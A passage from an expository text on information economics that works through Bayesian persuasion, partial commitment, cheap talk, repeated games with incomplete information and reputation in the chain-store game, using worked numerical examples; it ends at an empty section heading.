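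A rational receiver can't do worse with a signal than without one, because it could always ignore the signal. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that people who systematically lose from attempts to persuade them are probably not fully rational.

The receiver does better if the sender's choice of experiment is limited. If the law allowed only a fully revealing experiment or none, the sender would choose to reveal, because approval would then come half the time instead of never. Each player's payoff would be 1/2. No such law is needed in the interval model.

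A receiver that can investigate for itself may also do better. Suppose that after seeing the signal, it can learn the state by giving up 0.2 of its payoff. At belief *p*, investigating is worth *p* − 0.2 and approving is worth 3*p* − 2, so the receiver approves without investigating only if *p* is at least 0.9. The sender then does best by reporting "good" in every good case and one bad case in nine, which produces beliefs of 0 and 0.9. Approval falls to 56 percent, and the receiver gets 0.39 without ever investigating. Kamenica reports a general result by Matyskova that the option to investigate never helps the sender but can help or harm the receiver.

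### An experiment that nobody expected

So far we have taken each experiment as given, found the receiver's reply to its results, and then let the sender pick the experiment with the best outcome for the sender. Watson objects that this solves only part of the game, because a full solution must also specify what the receiver believes after an experiment that the sender would not choose in equilibrium.

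Suppose chance draws the state first and the sender then chooses an experiment without seeing the state. In one weak PBE, the sender chooses the fully revealing experiment and the receiver approves half the time. If the sender chose the experiment with *g* = 1 and *b* = 1/2 and it produced the report "good", the receiver would be certain that the state was bad and would reject. Weak PBE allows this belief because the information set is off-path and the report is possible in the bad state. The sender would get 0 instead of 1/2, so it chooses full disclosure.

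Weak PBE allows many other outcomes, but in all of them the sender wins approval at least half the time. The sender can always choose the fully revealing experiment, and a result that occurs only in the good state must convince the receiver that the state is good. Any experiment with *g* = 1 and *b* between 0 and 1/2 can be the equilibrium choice if the receiver treats every other choice as bad news, so the approval rate can be anything from 50 to 75 percent.

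Watson criticizes economists for dismissing full-disclosure equilibria without naming a condition on beliefs that excludes them, though he doesn't insist that full disclosure is an unreasonable prediction. Krähmer's published 2021 article even relies on a similar construction for one of its main results.

The "no signalling what you don't know" condition rules out the receiver's belief, as it did in the example of the pointless fee. After seeing which experiment the sender chose, the receiver must still consider the two states equally likely. A "good" report is twice as likely in the good state as in the bad one, so it raises the receiver's belief that the state is good to 2/3.

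Plain consistency gives the same belief and also works with infinitely many experiments. Watson imagines that chance secretly runs every possible experiment at the start, and that the sender's choice only determines which result the receiver sees. On seeing "good" from the unexpected experiment, the receiver concludes, as Watson puts it, that the sender departed from its strategy and that chance did not. The sender's choice had probability zero, but a "good" result from this experiment had probability 3/4 from the start, so the receiver can apply Bayes' rule to it and again gets 2/3.

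The sender can now do better than full disclosure. If *b* is 0.49, the belief after "good" is slightly above 2/3, and the receiver approves in 74.5 percent of cases. By raising *b* towards 0.5, the sender can get as close to 75 percent as it likes, so in equilibrium it must get 75 percent, and the receiver must approve when indifferent. Our assumption that an indifferent receiver approves therefore does not affect the result here. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) shows this more generally for games in which the sender's equilibrium payoff is unique. The assumption would matter if a right approval earned the receiver nothing, because no experiment could then make the receiver strictly prefer to approve.

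Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid the problem by defining equilibrium so that the receiver applies Bayes' rule after every experiment. Their solution concept is a form of subgame perfection. If chance draws the state after the sender's choice, as in Kamenica's timeline, subgame perfection alone is enough, because each experiment starts a subgame in which the receiver must reply optimally to the results. If chance moves first, subgame perfection is not enough, because the receiver doesn't know the state and so no subgame starts after the experiment is chosen.

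Chance cannot always be made to move last. Watson's example has two pairs of senders and receivers, each with its own state, and each sender has seen the other pair's state. Postponing each state until its own receiver has moved would require each receiver to move before the other, which is impossible.

### A sender that already knows something

Sellers and prosecutors often know something about the state before they choose what to test. Under plain consistency, the choice of an unexpected experiment can reveal only what the sender knew when choosing it.

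Suppose the sender in the approval example has seen a clue that is right three times in four. The worst the receiver can infer from an unexpected choice of experiment is that the clue was unfavourable, which puts the probability of the good state at 1/4. If the experiment has *g* = 1 and *b* = 1/6, a "good" report raises this to (1/4) / (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/6) = 2/3. So whatever the receiver infers from the choice, the sender can be practically sure of approval in every good case and in a sixth of the bad ones. With no clue, the sender could get approval in half of the bad cases.

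If the sender knows the state, the figure is zero, since the receiver may take any unexpected choice as a sign of the bad state unless the result proves otherwise. In *Interim Bayesian Persuasion*, Perez-Richet (2014) studied such a sender, who learns whether its type is high or low and then chooses how to be tested. In the approval example, the sender can still guarantee approval in the good state by choosing the fully revealing experiment, while the approval rate in the bad state can be anything from 0 to 50 percent. Overall approval again lies between 50 and 75 percent, but now even sequential equilibrium, in a version with finitely many experiments, doesn't narrow the range.

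Koessler and Skreta (2022), in *Informed Information Design*, find a wider range of equilibria when the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty, including one with no disclosure and no convictions. Their definition of PBE allows the judge to infer from the choice of experiment that the defendant is innocent, and to keep that belief whatever the result. Watson points out that this definition does not require sequential rationality at every information set. If it did, the judge would have to convict on proof of guilt, and a prosecutor with a guilty defendant would provide that proof.

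Koessler and Skreta agree that such equilibria are unreasonable, and propose a stricter test called interim optimality. An outcome fails if, for some other experiment and some belief about which types would choose it, every type included in that belief would strictly gain when the receiver acts on it. In the approval example, an outcome passes if the receiver approves in every good case and in no more than half of the bad ones. The 75 percent outcome passes, so a sender that learns the state too early can still do as well as a committed one, but isn't guaranteed to.

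When the receiver has more than two actions, a sender can do worse by learning the state before choosing what to disclose. In one of Koessler and Skreta's variations, a judge gives twenty years if the probability of guilt is at least 1/3 and thirty if it is at least 2/3, and the prosecutor values these sentences at 2 and 3. Let the prior be 1/6. A prosecutor who commits before learning whether the defendant is guilty would leave the judge with a belief of 1/3 half the time, for an average payoff of 1. But a prosecutor who already knows that the defendant is guilty gets only 2 this way and could get 3 by proving it. To remove that incentive, the disclosure rule must give the prosecutor 3 whenever the defendant is guilty. The best such rule leaves the judge with a belief of 2/3 a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.75.

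In another of their examples, the committed sender's solution is not even a Nash equilibrium when the sender chooses the experiment after learning the state. The receiver chooses left or right, and in each state it wants the action that the sender doesn't. The sender gets 3 from left in state 1, 1 from right in state 2, and 0 otherwise. State 1 has probability 3/4. The best experiment for a committed sender gives it an expected payoff of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. An informed sender could switch to an uninformative experiment, after which the receiver would go left with some probability. The sender gains by switching in state 1 if that probability is above 1/3, and in state 2 if it is below 1. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so the sender always gains by switching in at least one state.

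## What if the sender cannot be held to its disclosure rule?

In the approval example, a sender committed to its disclosure rule wins approval in 75 percent of cases, while one that can say anything never wins it. Many real senders are only partly committed. A company may announce how it will test a product and then pressure the laboratory, or run further tests and publish only the favourable results.

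### A rule that holds only some of the time

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender that announces an experiment and relies on an institution to carry it out. With probability *r*, the institution does so as announced. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and sends any message it likes. The receiver sees the message but not whether it came from the experiment or the sender. The model reduces to full commitment when *r* is 1 and to cheap talk when *r* is 0.

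In the approval example, a sender that can choose the message always sends "good". Suppose the announced experiment reports "good" every time in the good state and with probability *a* in the bad state. In the bad state, the receiver then sees "good" with probability *ra* + (1 − *r*). It approves only if this is at most 1/2. The sender wants as much approval as it can get, so it aims for exactly 1/2, which gives

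*a* = 1 − 1/(2*r*)

| Probability *r* that the rule holds | False "good" reports the rule allows | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of bad cases | 75% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 75% |
| 0.5 | none | 75% |
| 0.4 | no rule works | 0% |

As the institution becomes less reliable, the sender announces a more honest rule to make up for the false reports it will send when it gets the chance. At *r* = 1/2 the rule is completely honest, so the sender cannot compensate for any further loss of reliability. At *r* = 0.4, "good" arrives in 60 percent of bad cases even under an honest rule. The receiver's belief after "good" is then 1/1.6 = 0.625, so it rejects. Giving the institution a special message of its own would not help, because the sender would copy any message that won approval.

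Lipnowski and colleagues, who study senders that care only about what the receiver does, call such a drop a collapse of trust. If commitment benefits such a sender at some prior, a collapse happens at some prior and some value of *r*. It rarely happens at *r* = 1, so the full-commitment solution is usually robust to small lapses in commitment. An exception is a receiver that gains nothing from a correct approval. It would approve only when certain that approval was correct, so any chance of interference would end approval altogether.

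The receiver in the approval example averages 0 at every value of *r*, but a receiver with more than two actions can gain from a less reliable sender. Lipnowski and colleagues describe a national leader who wants a firm to invest and relies on the central bank's reports about the economy. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, nothing if that probability is below 1/4, and 1 in between. The prior is 1/2. With full commitment, the leader orders a vague report that moves the firm's belief to 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability. Investment averages 1.5, and the firm earns no more than it would without the report. If *r* is 2/3, only a fully revealing report can still persuade the firm to invest 2. Investment then averages 4/3, and the firm's profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. If *r* falls further, the leader can do no better than an investment of 1.

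*Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) shows that in the interval model, both players can do better with even a little commitment than with cheap talk, and better still with full commitment, however large the sender's bias.

### Free talk by a sender that always wants the same thing

The sender in the approval example prefers approval in every state. Salespeople on commission and politicians seeking election are in a similar position. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that cheap talk can help such senders if the receiver has more than two actions, even though one might expect nobody to believe them.

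In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. Exactly one reform is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if it is good with probability at least 3/4. Whichever reform is good, the think tank's payoff is 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 if neither does.

Honest advice is not an equilibrium, because the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Suppose it instead recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. After that recommendation, the lawmaker believes reform 2 is good with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 and is indifferent, so it may pass the reform half the time. The think tank then expects 1 from either recommendation, so it has no reason to deviate from this rule. It would get 0 if it said nothing.

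Lipnowski and Ravid prove that free talk can give such a sender a payoff *s*, higher than it would get by saying nothing, exactly when some experiment gives it at least *s* after every result. The sender can then blur the more favourable messages until they give it no more than the least favourable one. In the think tank's case, full disclosure gives 1 or 2, so free talk can give 1. In the approval example, every experiment sometimes leaves the receiver's belief at 1/2 or lower, which leads to rejection, so free talk gives 0.

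A committed sender gets the average payoff over the results instead of the worst. If the think tank could commit to the same recommendations, the lawmaker could safely pass reform 2 whenever the think tank recommended it. That happens two thirds of the time, so the think tank would average 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. On the graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief, a committed sender can join any two points with a straight line, while one that cannot commit can join only points of equal height.

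The gap between the sender's payoffs with and without commitment can also be small. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a broker who earns a fee on each trade and knows an investor's ideal holding. Suppose the ideal is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the investor now holds 1/2, and the fee makes the investor stop 0.1 short of its best estimate of the ideal. Without commitment, the broker does best by revealing only whether the ideal is above or below 1/2. Either report moves the investor's estimate by 1/4, so the investor trades 0.15 in both cases and the broker has no reason to lie. With commitment, the broker would reveal the exact number, but the average trade would rise only to 0.16.

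When there are finitely many states and actions, Lipnowski and Ravid find that for almost every prior, either cheap talk already gets the sender its favourite outcome or the sender does strictly better with commitment. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2024) studies a sender that publicly commits to an experiment but sees the result privately and reports it by cheap talk. If the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, the possible outcomes are the same as in ordinary cheap talk.

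### When is commitment worth nothing?

Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, study when commitment has no value to the sender, meaning that some cheap-talk equilibrium gives the sender as much as the best experiment would. They assume finitely many states and actions, and allow the sender's preferences to depend on the state. They prove that, for all payoffs except a set of measure zero (such as those with exact ties), commitment has no value exactly when some best experiment does not randomise, meaning that each state always leads to the same signal.

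The approval example is consistent with the theorem. The best experiment randomises, reporting "good" in half of the bad cases, and commitment raises approval from 0 to 75 percent. If the receiver lost only 0.8 from a wrong approval, the best experiment would disclose nothing, which requires no randomising, and commitment would not help the sender. Commitment can still help a sender that is forbidden to randomise. In the original example, such a sender would disclose everything and win approval half the time, compared with never under cheap talk.

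To see why the theorem holds, suppose that the best experiment does not randomise. Generically, the receiver then has a strictly best reply to each signal. If the sender in some state preferred the reply to another signal, it could design the experiment to send that signal occasionally in that state without changing the receiver's replies. The sender would gain, so the original experiment could not have been the best one. The sender therefore has no reason to switch signals in any state and would send the same signals without commitment.

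Conversely, suppose cheap talk achieves the commitment payoff. The receiver then generically doesn't randomise, because that would require both players to be indifferent between the same two actions at the same belief. The sender is generically not indifferent between any two actions in any state, so it has no need to randomise.

This argument depends on the receiver's reply staying the same when the signal becomes slightly less reliable. In the interval model, the receiver can choose any number and adjusts to every small change in its belief. The sender's best experiment in that model is full disclosure, which doesn't randomise, yet commitment is still valuable.

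Kamenica and Lin also calculate how often commitment is worthless when every payoff of both players is drawn at random. With *n* actions the share is at least 1/*n*ⁿ (1/4 for two actions, 1/27 for three), and it approaches that bound as the number of states grows. Commitment can therefore be worthless without a special coincidence of payoffs, but people's interests are not random draws, so we can't infer from this how common such cases are in practice.

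*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) considers a sender that knows the state and cannot commit to a disclosure rule, and that may be vague but not lie. Such a sender can generally do as well as one that can commit only if the best disclosure rule does not randomise. In the approval example it does worse, and approval stays at 50 percent.

### When the receiver can check only the totals

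Employers can often see how many A grades a university awards but not how it chose the students who got them. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a disclosure rule credible if the sender can't gain by changing which cases get which messages while keeping the overall frequency of each message the same.

Suppose the sender in the approval example has thousands of products and has promised to label 75 percent of them "good". If it swaps the labels of a good and a bad product, it wins the same number of approvals and values them all equally, so the best experiment is credible. Lin and Liu show that this holds for any sender whose preferences don't depend on the state, so publishing the total for each label is as good as committing to the whole rule.

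Such a sender is indifferent between keeping the rule and breaking it. But suppose a rejected good product is worth 0.1 to the sender, perhaps because the sender can sell it elsewhere. The sender would then label every bad product "good" and fill the rest of its quota with half of the good ones. The receiver's belief after "good" would be 1/3, and it would reject. Changing the quota would not help. If the receiver approved products with some label, the products without it would include some bad ones, and the sender would gain by moving the label from a good product to one of those.

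Lin and Liu's example is a used-car dealer, for whom an unsold good car is worth more than an unsold bad one. In a market where prices adjust to what buyers believe, they find that a seller able to commit would reveal everything, while a seller cannot credibly reveal anything useful if buyers can check only how often it sends each message. By contrast, a school that gains more from placing able students than weak ones would lose by swapping their grades, so its best grading policy is credible.

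### Private tests and selective disclosure

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, divide commitment into three parts: the receiver knows which experiment the sender chose, the sender discloses every result, and the results are genuine. They keep only the third. The sender runs tests in private. How many it runs depends on luck, and the receiver doesn't know the number. The sender then shows whichever results it likes.

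Suppose the sender in the approval example is equally likely to be able to run one test or two. Each test always reports "good" in the good state and does so with probability 0.38 in the bad state. The sender runs every test it can and shows one "good" result if it gets any. In the bad state, it gets at least one with probability 0.38 from one test and 0.62 from two, or 1/2 on average. If the receiver ignored the possibility of hidden results, a "good" result would raise its belief that the state is good to 0.72. Because the receiver allows for hidden results, its belief rises only to 2/3. It still approves, and the approval rate is 75 percent.

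Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can get the same payoff as with commitment in some weak PBE if the receiver has a "punishing" reply to unexpected disclosures. This reply must be optimal for the receiver under some belief, and the sender must never prefer it to the replies it gets under the best experiment. Such a reply always exists if the sender's preferences don't depend on the state.

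They also assume that the sender can always run at least one test. If it sometimes can't, it can match the payoff it would get with commitment only if, in every state, the best experiment leads to the sender's least preferred reply at least as often as the sender has no test. In the approval example, the best experiment never leads to rejection in the good state, so any chance of having no test lowers the sender's payoff. If the sender has no test one time in five, the probability of approval can't exceed 60 percent.

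The choice of weak PBE matters in the sentencing example, where a committed prosecutor would leave the judge with a belief of 1/3 half the time, enough for twenty years but not for thirty. A prosecutor with a spare test could secretly learn the truth and present the result only if it proved guilt, raising the sentence from twenty years to thirty. Weak PBE can prevent this only by allowing the judge to doubt an unexpected proof of guilt and so give no more than twenty years.

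Dai and colleagues rule out such beliefs. In their model, the sender runs a public test, then, if it can, runs private tests and chooses which results to show. They use perfect extended Bayesian equilibrium, which links beliefs through a conditional probability system, so the judge must accept proof. They show that if the prosecutor is equally likely to have no private test or one private test, no equilibrium gives it the payoff it would get with commitment.

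Their general condition concerns the beliefs that the best experiment produces. A belief is credible if the sender would not gain by proving any state the belief leaves possible. The belief of 1/3 in the sentencing example is not credible, because proof of guilt would bring a longer sentence. In the approval example, both beliefs, 0 and 2/3, are credible. At 2/3 the sender already gets approval, its best outcome, so proving that the state is good would add nothing.

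For games in which higher states favour higher actions and the sender always wants a higher action, Dai and colleagues prove that if every belief is credible, some equilibrium gives the sender the committed payoff, whatever the receiver thinks about the number of private tests. If some belief is not credible, the result depends on how uncertain the receiver is about the number of tests. A receiver that knows the number can ask to see that many results, and the sender can run uninformative tests to show it is hiding nothing. If the receiver is almost sure of the number, some equilibrium comes close to the committed payoff.

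If many numbers of tests are about equally likely, every equilibrium falls short. A sender with an extra test could copy a sender without it and use the extra test to look for proof. Each additional test would therefore be worth at least some fixed amount, and with enough possible tests the gains would add up to more than the sender's maximum payoff.

The two papers agree when they use similar rules about beliefs. Arieli and Stewart also consider a stricter equilibrium, in which the receiver must accept proof even when it is unexpected. When the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, the condition they need with this equilibrium is the same as credibility.

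### Do real senders commit?

The main objection to full commitment is that outsiders can seldom see whether a sender follows its rule. Lin and Liu give schools and credit rating agencies as examples. Lyu and Suen add think tanks and the research departments of financial firms, whose readers usually lack the data to check their conclusions. Even a legal duty to disclose may not be enough. According to Dai and colleagues, drug companies do not always publish post-approval trials on time, although the law requires it. Merck, for instance, delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

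Defenders of the commitment assumption point out that companies falsify data less often than they hide or delay them, and usually face harsher penalties for falsifying them. It is therefore more plausible to assume that a sender's results are genuine than that they are complete. In the approval example, genuine results are enough to give the same outcome as full commitment if the sender can always run a test. A rule that holds half the time is also enough, as is a published total. A sender that meets many receivers may also keep to its rule to protect its reputation. Economists can therefore use full commitment as a shortcut for several weaker assumptions, at least when the receiver only approves or rejects and the sender always wants approval.

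The shortcut still favours the sender, because these results describe the sender's best equilibrium and there are usually others. Dai and colleagues find one for the case where the number of private tests has no upper limit. In it, the sender reveals everything in its public test, because the receiver would suspect a hidden bad result however many good ones it saw. In the approval example, the receiver then approves 50 percent of the time.

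Randomisation also makes a rule harder to enforce. If a sender promises full disclosure but calls a bad product "good", an auditor who later learns the product was bad knows the sender broke its promise. If the rule allows "good" in half of the bad cases, one false report doesn't prove a breach, and the auditor has to count many cases. But by Kamenica and Lin's theorem, when states and actions are finite, the best rule generically randomises whenever commitment is valuable. An enforcer that can check only single cases could hold the sender in the approval example to full disclosure, but not to the rule that wins approval 75 percent of the time.

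## How much does an informed player reveal over many rounds?

A player who acts on private information in every round reveals it, and an opponent can use it in later rounds. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem between 1966 and 1968 in reports for the US Disarmament Agency. According to Forges, one of their themes was that American forces would reveal what they knew by using it, which could be disastrous in the long run.

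### When to conceal and when to reveal

Their basic model is a zero-sum game, in which one player wins what the other loses. Chance picks the state once, and only the row player learns it. The two players then play the same game many times. Both see every move, but the column player doesn't see its payoffs, since they would reveal the state.

Suppose the row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses left or right. The row player wins 1 at top-left in state 1 and at bottom-right in state 2, and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the column player's belief that the state is 1.

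If the row player ignores what it knows, top-left is worth *p* to it on average and bottom-right is worth 1 − *p*. Playing top with probability *x* then earns *xp* against left and (1 − *x*)(1 − *p*) against right. The two are equal when *x* = 1 − *p*, which guarantees

*u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)

The column player can hold the row player to this amount by playing left with probability 1 − *p*. At *p* = 1/2, the row player wins 1/4 per round.

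The row player could win 1/2 in the first round by playing top in state 1 and bottom in state 2. But the column player would then know the state and would avoid the only outcome in which it loses anything. Over 100 rounds, the row player would win 1/2 in total instead of 25.

Using only some of the information doesn't help for long either. Suppose the row player plays top with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2. It wins 3/8 in that round, a gain of 1/8 over concealment. The column player's belief then moves to 3/4 or 1/4, where concealment wins only 3/16 per round, so the row player wins 1/16 less in every later round. In a long game it should conceal what it knows until close to the end.

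If the payoffs change sign, the row player loses 1 wherever it used to win 1. A row player that ignores its information then loses *p*(1 − *p*) per round, or 1/4 at *p* = 1/2. It can avoid all losses by always playing bottom in state 1 and top in state 2. Its first move reveals the state, but the column player cannot gain from knowing it.

### The general theorem

Aumann and Maschler proved that the most the row player can get in a long game is the concave closure of *u* at the prior. The same construction gives a committed sender's best payoff. In the first game, *u* is already concave, so the row player gains nothing by moving the column player's belief. In the reversed game, *u* is convex and equals 0 at both ends, so its concave closure is 0 everywhere and the row player reveals everything.

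Partial disclosure can also be best, as in an example from Forges with three columns. The table gives the row player's winnings.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, top | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1, bottom | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| State 2, top | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| State 2, bottom | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At a prior of 1/2, the row player earns 0 by concealing the state, because the column player can always play right. Fully revealing the state also earns 0, because the column player then plays centre in state 1 and left in state 2. Suppose instead that the row player picks one move at the start, top with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, and repeats it in every round. After seeing top, the column player believes that the state is 1 with probability 3/4, and would lose 1.5 per round by playing left and 0.5 by playing centre or right. The case of bottom is symmetric, so the row player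 wins at least 1/2 per round.

In general, the row player uses its early moves as signals to produce the beliefs it wants, then plays as if it knew nothing beyond what they revealed. Forges explains in the lecture slides *Fifty six years of cheap talk* that these signals have a negligible effect on its average payoff because the game is very long and they take only a few rounds.

To see why the row player can't get more, return to the first game. Suppose it plays top with probability *s* in state 1 and *t* in state 2, while the column player, having predicted this strategy, plays left with probability 1 − *p*. The row player then wins

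*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *t*)

By Bayes' rule, the column player's belief moves in that round by an average distance of 2*p*(1 − *p*) times the gap between *s* and *t*. So the most the row player can gain in a round by using its information is half that average distance.

Beliefs can't keep moving by large amounts. The next belief must on average equal the present one, so the sequence of beliefs is a martingale. The expected squares of a martingale's steps add up to the variance of its final value. For a belief that starts at 1/2 and stays between 0 and 1, this variance is at most 1/4. Over *T* rounds, the average distances the belief moves can therefore add up to at most √*T*/2, and the row player's extra winnings to at most √*T*/4. That is at most 0.025 per round in a game of 100 rounds and 0.0025 in a game of 10,000.

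The martingale property also explains why the concave closure of *u* limits what the row player can earn. Once the belief has almost stopped moving, the row player earns roughly *u* at the belief reached. These beliefs average to the prior, so the average of *u* over them can't exceed the concave closure at the prior.

The row player does as well as if it had committed to a disclosure rule, although it already knows the state and can't commit. This is possible because a player in a zero-sum game loses nothing when the opponent correctly predicts its strategy.

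### Conversations

When interests partly agree, the informed player may prefer to talk. In a cheap-talk game, an informed player who is willing to send either of two messages in the same state must expect the same payoff from both. This limits what a single message can convey, but a conversation can convey more because the players can let chance decide what happens after a message.

The players can choose between two plans at random with a jointly controlled lottery, which Forges traces to a 1968 report by Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns. Both players say "one" or "two" at the same moment, each picking either word with probability 1/2. They follow one plan if the words match and the other if they differ. As long as one player chooses evenly, the other can't change the odds. Similar lotteries can produce any other odds.

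*The art of conversation* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) added such a lottery to Crawford and Sobel's interval model. When the sender's bias is 0.3, a single message conveys nothing, and the receiver's expected loss is 0.0833. The following conversation reduces that loss slightly. Its structure comes from *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017), and the numbers solve that paper's equilibrium conditions for this bias.

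1. The sender says whether the state is between 0.04 and 0.972. If it is, the talk ends and the receiver chooses the midpoint, 0.506.
2. If it isn't, a jointly controlled lottery ends the talk with probability 0.77. The receiver then knows only that the state is near 0 or near 1, and chooses 0.414.
3. If the talk goes on, the sender says which end the state is at, and the receiver chooses 0.02 or 0.986.

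A sender near 0 wants the receiver to choose about 0.3, so it prefers 0.414 to 0.506 and 0.506 to 0.02. A sender near 1 wants about 1.3, so it prefers 0.986 to 0.506 and 0.506 to 0.414. If the talk always ended after the first message, senders near 1 would claim to be in the middle to get 0.506. If it always continued, senders near 0 would do the same. If it ends after the first message with probability 0.77, a sender at either boundary is indifferent between telling the truth and lying, and every other sender prefers to tell the truth.

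Neither player could run the lottery alone, because the receiver would always choose to hear more, and the sender would stop the talk near 0 and continue it near 1.

The conversation lowers the receiver's expected loss to 0.0793, and the sender's loss falls by the same amount. This 5 percent improvement is small, but a single message achieves nothing at this bias. Conversations of this type are possible up to a bias of 1/√8, or about 0.354. For biases between 1/8 and that limit, Chen and colleagues prove that each additional round improves the best conversation in the class they study. Below 1/8, two rounds do as well as any number. Players with closer interests can therefore need fewer rounds, although the one-message model suggests they would use more messages.

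*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) describes all the payoffs that conversation can achieve in two-player games where one player knows more than the other. It builds on a 1985 result by Hart about repeated games. The players alternate between messages from the informed player and lotteries they run together. A message changes the other player's belief but not the informed player's expected payoff in each state, because the informed player must be indifferent between its messages. A lottery changes the payoffs but not the belief, because its outcome gives no information about the state.

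Some outcomes are possible only if the conversation has no fixed limit. In a 1990 example by Forges, an employer talks with a job candidate who has private tastes for different tasks. Whatever those tastes are, the candidate does much better if the two can talk until they are finished than if they must stop after a number of rounds agreed in advance.

Disclosing information over several rounds can also help a sender who has proof. Forges and Frédéric Koessler give an example where an expert who talks first and certifies the facts later does better in every state than in any equilibrium where all disclosure happens at once.

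In the approval example, though, extra rounds of talk help neither player. Lipnowski and Ravid showed that a sender with the same preferences in every state can't gain from them, so the sender still gets 0. In other games with this kind of sender, extra rounds can help the receiver.

### Fighting to be taken for someone else

An informed player may also conceal its type in order to be feared. In the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten introduced, an incumbent firm faces a series of possible entrants, one in each of its markets. Each entrant sees what happened in the earlier markets. In one version, the payoffs in each market are:

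| | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares the market | 1/2 | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1/2 | −1 |

In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, every entrant enters and the incumbent always shares the market. The incumbent has no reason to fight the last entrant, so that entrant comes in whatever has happened before. Fighting the second-to-last entrant therefore deters nobody, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first market. This is surprising, because one would expect the incumbent to fight early entrants to deter later ones.

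Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, change one assumption. The entrants think there is a small chance that the incumbent is "strong", meaning it prefers fighting to sharing. A strong incumbent always fights. A weak one has the payoffs in the table but may fight to make entrants think it is strong. With these payoffs and a prior of 1/10 that the incumbent is strong, play goes as follows.

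| Entrants left | Belief that incumbent is strong | Entrant | Weak incumbent, if someone enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/10 | Stays out | Always fights |
| 4 | 1/10 | Stays out | Fights with probability 7/9 |
| 3 | 1/10 | Enters | Fights with probability 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4, after one fight | Stays out half the time | Fights with probability 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2, after two fights | Stays out half the time | Shares |

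An entrant enters only if the probability of a fight is at most 1/2. With three entrants left, that probability is 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/3 = 0.4, so the entrant enters. If the incumbent fights, the belief that it is strong rises to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. If it shares, the belief falls to 0 and all later entrants enter. The average of the two beliefs is 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 0 = 1/10, as the martingale property requires.

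The weak incumbent is willing to randomise because fighting lowers its payoff by 1 and gives it an even chance that the next entrant stays out, which is worth 2. With five or more entrants left, it would lose much more by revealing that it is weak, so it would fight for certain. The entrants expect this and stay out. They learn nothing, because a weak incumbent would behave like a strong one.

The number of markets in which entry is possible depends only on how much the entrants initially doubt that the incumbent is weak. If they start with a probability of one in a thousand that it is not weak, they stay out as long as more than ten markets are left. With a thousand markets, the weak incumbent earns almost 2 per market on average, compared with 0 if the entrants are certain that it is weak.

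Sequential equilibrium alone doesn't guarantee this result. Kreps and Wilson describe a game with two entrants and a prior of 2/3 that the incumbent is strong. In one sequential equilibrium, both types share the first market because the second entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude such beliefs by requiring that a fight never makes the incumbent look weaker. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion also excludes them. If the second entrant stayed out after a fight, a weak incumbent would still be worse off by 1 for having fought, while a strong one would be better off by 1.

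Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result with a different kind of doubt about the incumbent. In their model the ordinary incumbent always loses by fighting, but entrants allow for a small chance that the firm follows a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing. A firm can then recover the cost of a price war in other markets, whereas many economists had argued that price wars against newcomers are irrational because they cost more than they can recover. As the doubt shrinks towards zero, the threat still deters entrants, but fights become very rare. The absence of price wars is therefore not evidence that the threat has no effect.

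If the entrant also has a reputation to protect, fights become common. Kreps and Wilson consider a single entrant that can enter repeatedly and might itself be strong, meaning it gains from entering even if the incumbent fights. A weak entrant and a weak incumbent may then both keep fighting, each hoping the other will give in first.

### Which small doubt?

These results depend on which unusual type the entrants consider possible. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* that a small chance of an incumbent that always shares would change nothing. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that if the theorist can choose the unusual type, a small chance of that type can support almost any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the one-round game.

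Fudenberg and David Levine answered this objection in 1989 for a patient player who faces a series of short-lived opponents. They allow many unusual types, provided that one of them always makes the move the patient player would most like to commit to. In the chain-store game, this type always fights. Suppose entrants initially give it a probability of 1/1000 and the incumbent fights every entrant. With the payoffs above, an entrant comes in only if it thinks the probability of a fight is at most 1/2, so each fight at least doubles the probability that the incumbent is the committed type. That probability can double at most nine times without exceeding 1, so the incumbent faces entry at most nine times. A patient incumbent can therefore earn almost 2 per market in any Nash equilibrium, whatever other types the entrants consider possible.

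This argument needs short-lived opponents. As Wolitzky explains, a long-lived opponent may worry that the other player will change its behaviour once the opponent responds as desired, and no record of past play can rule that out.

### A record of honesty

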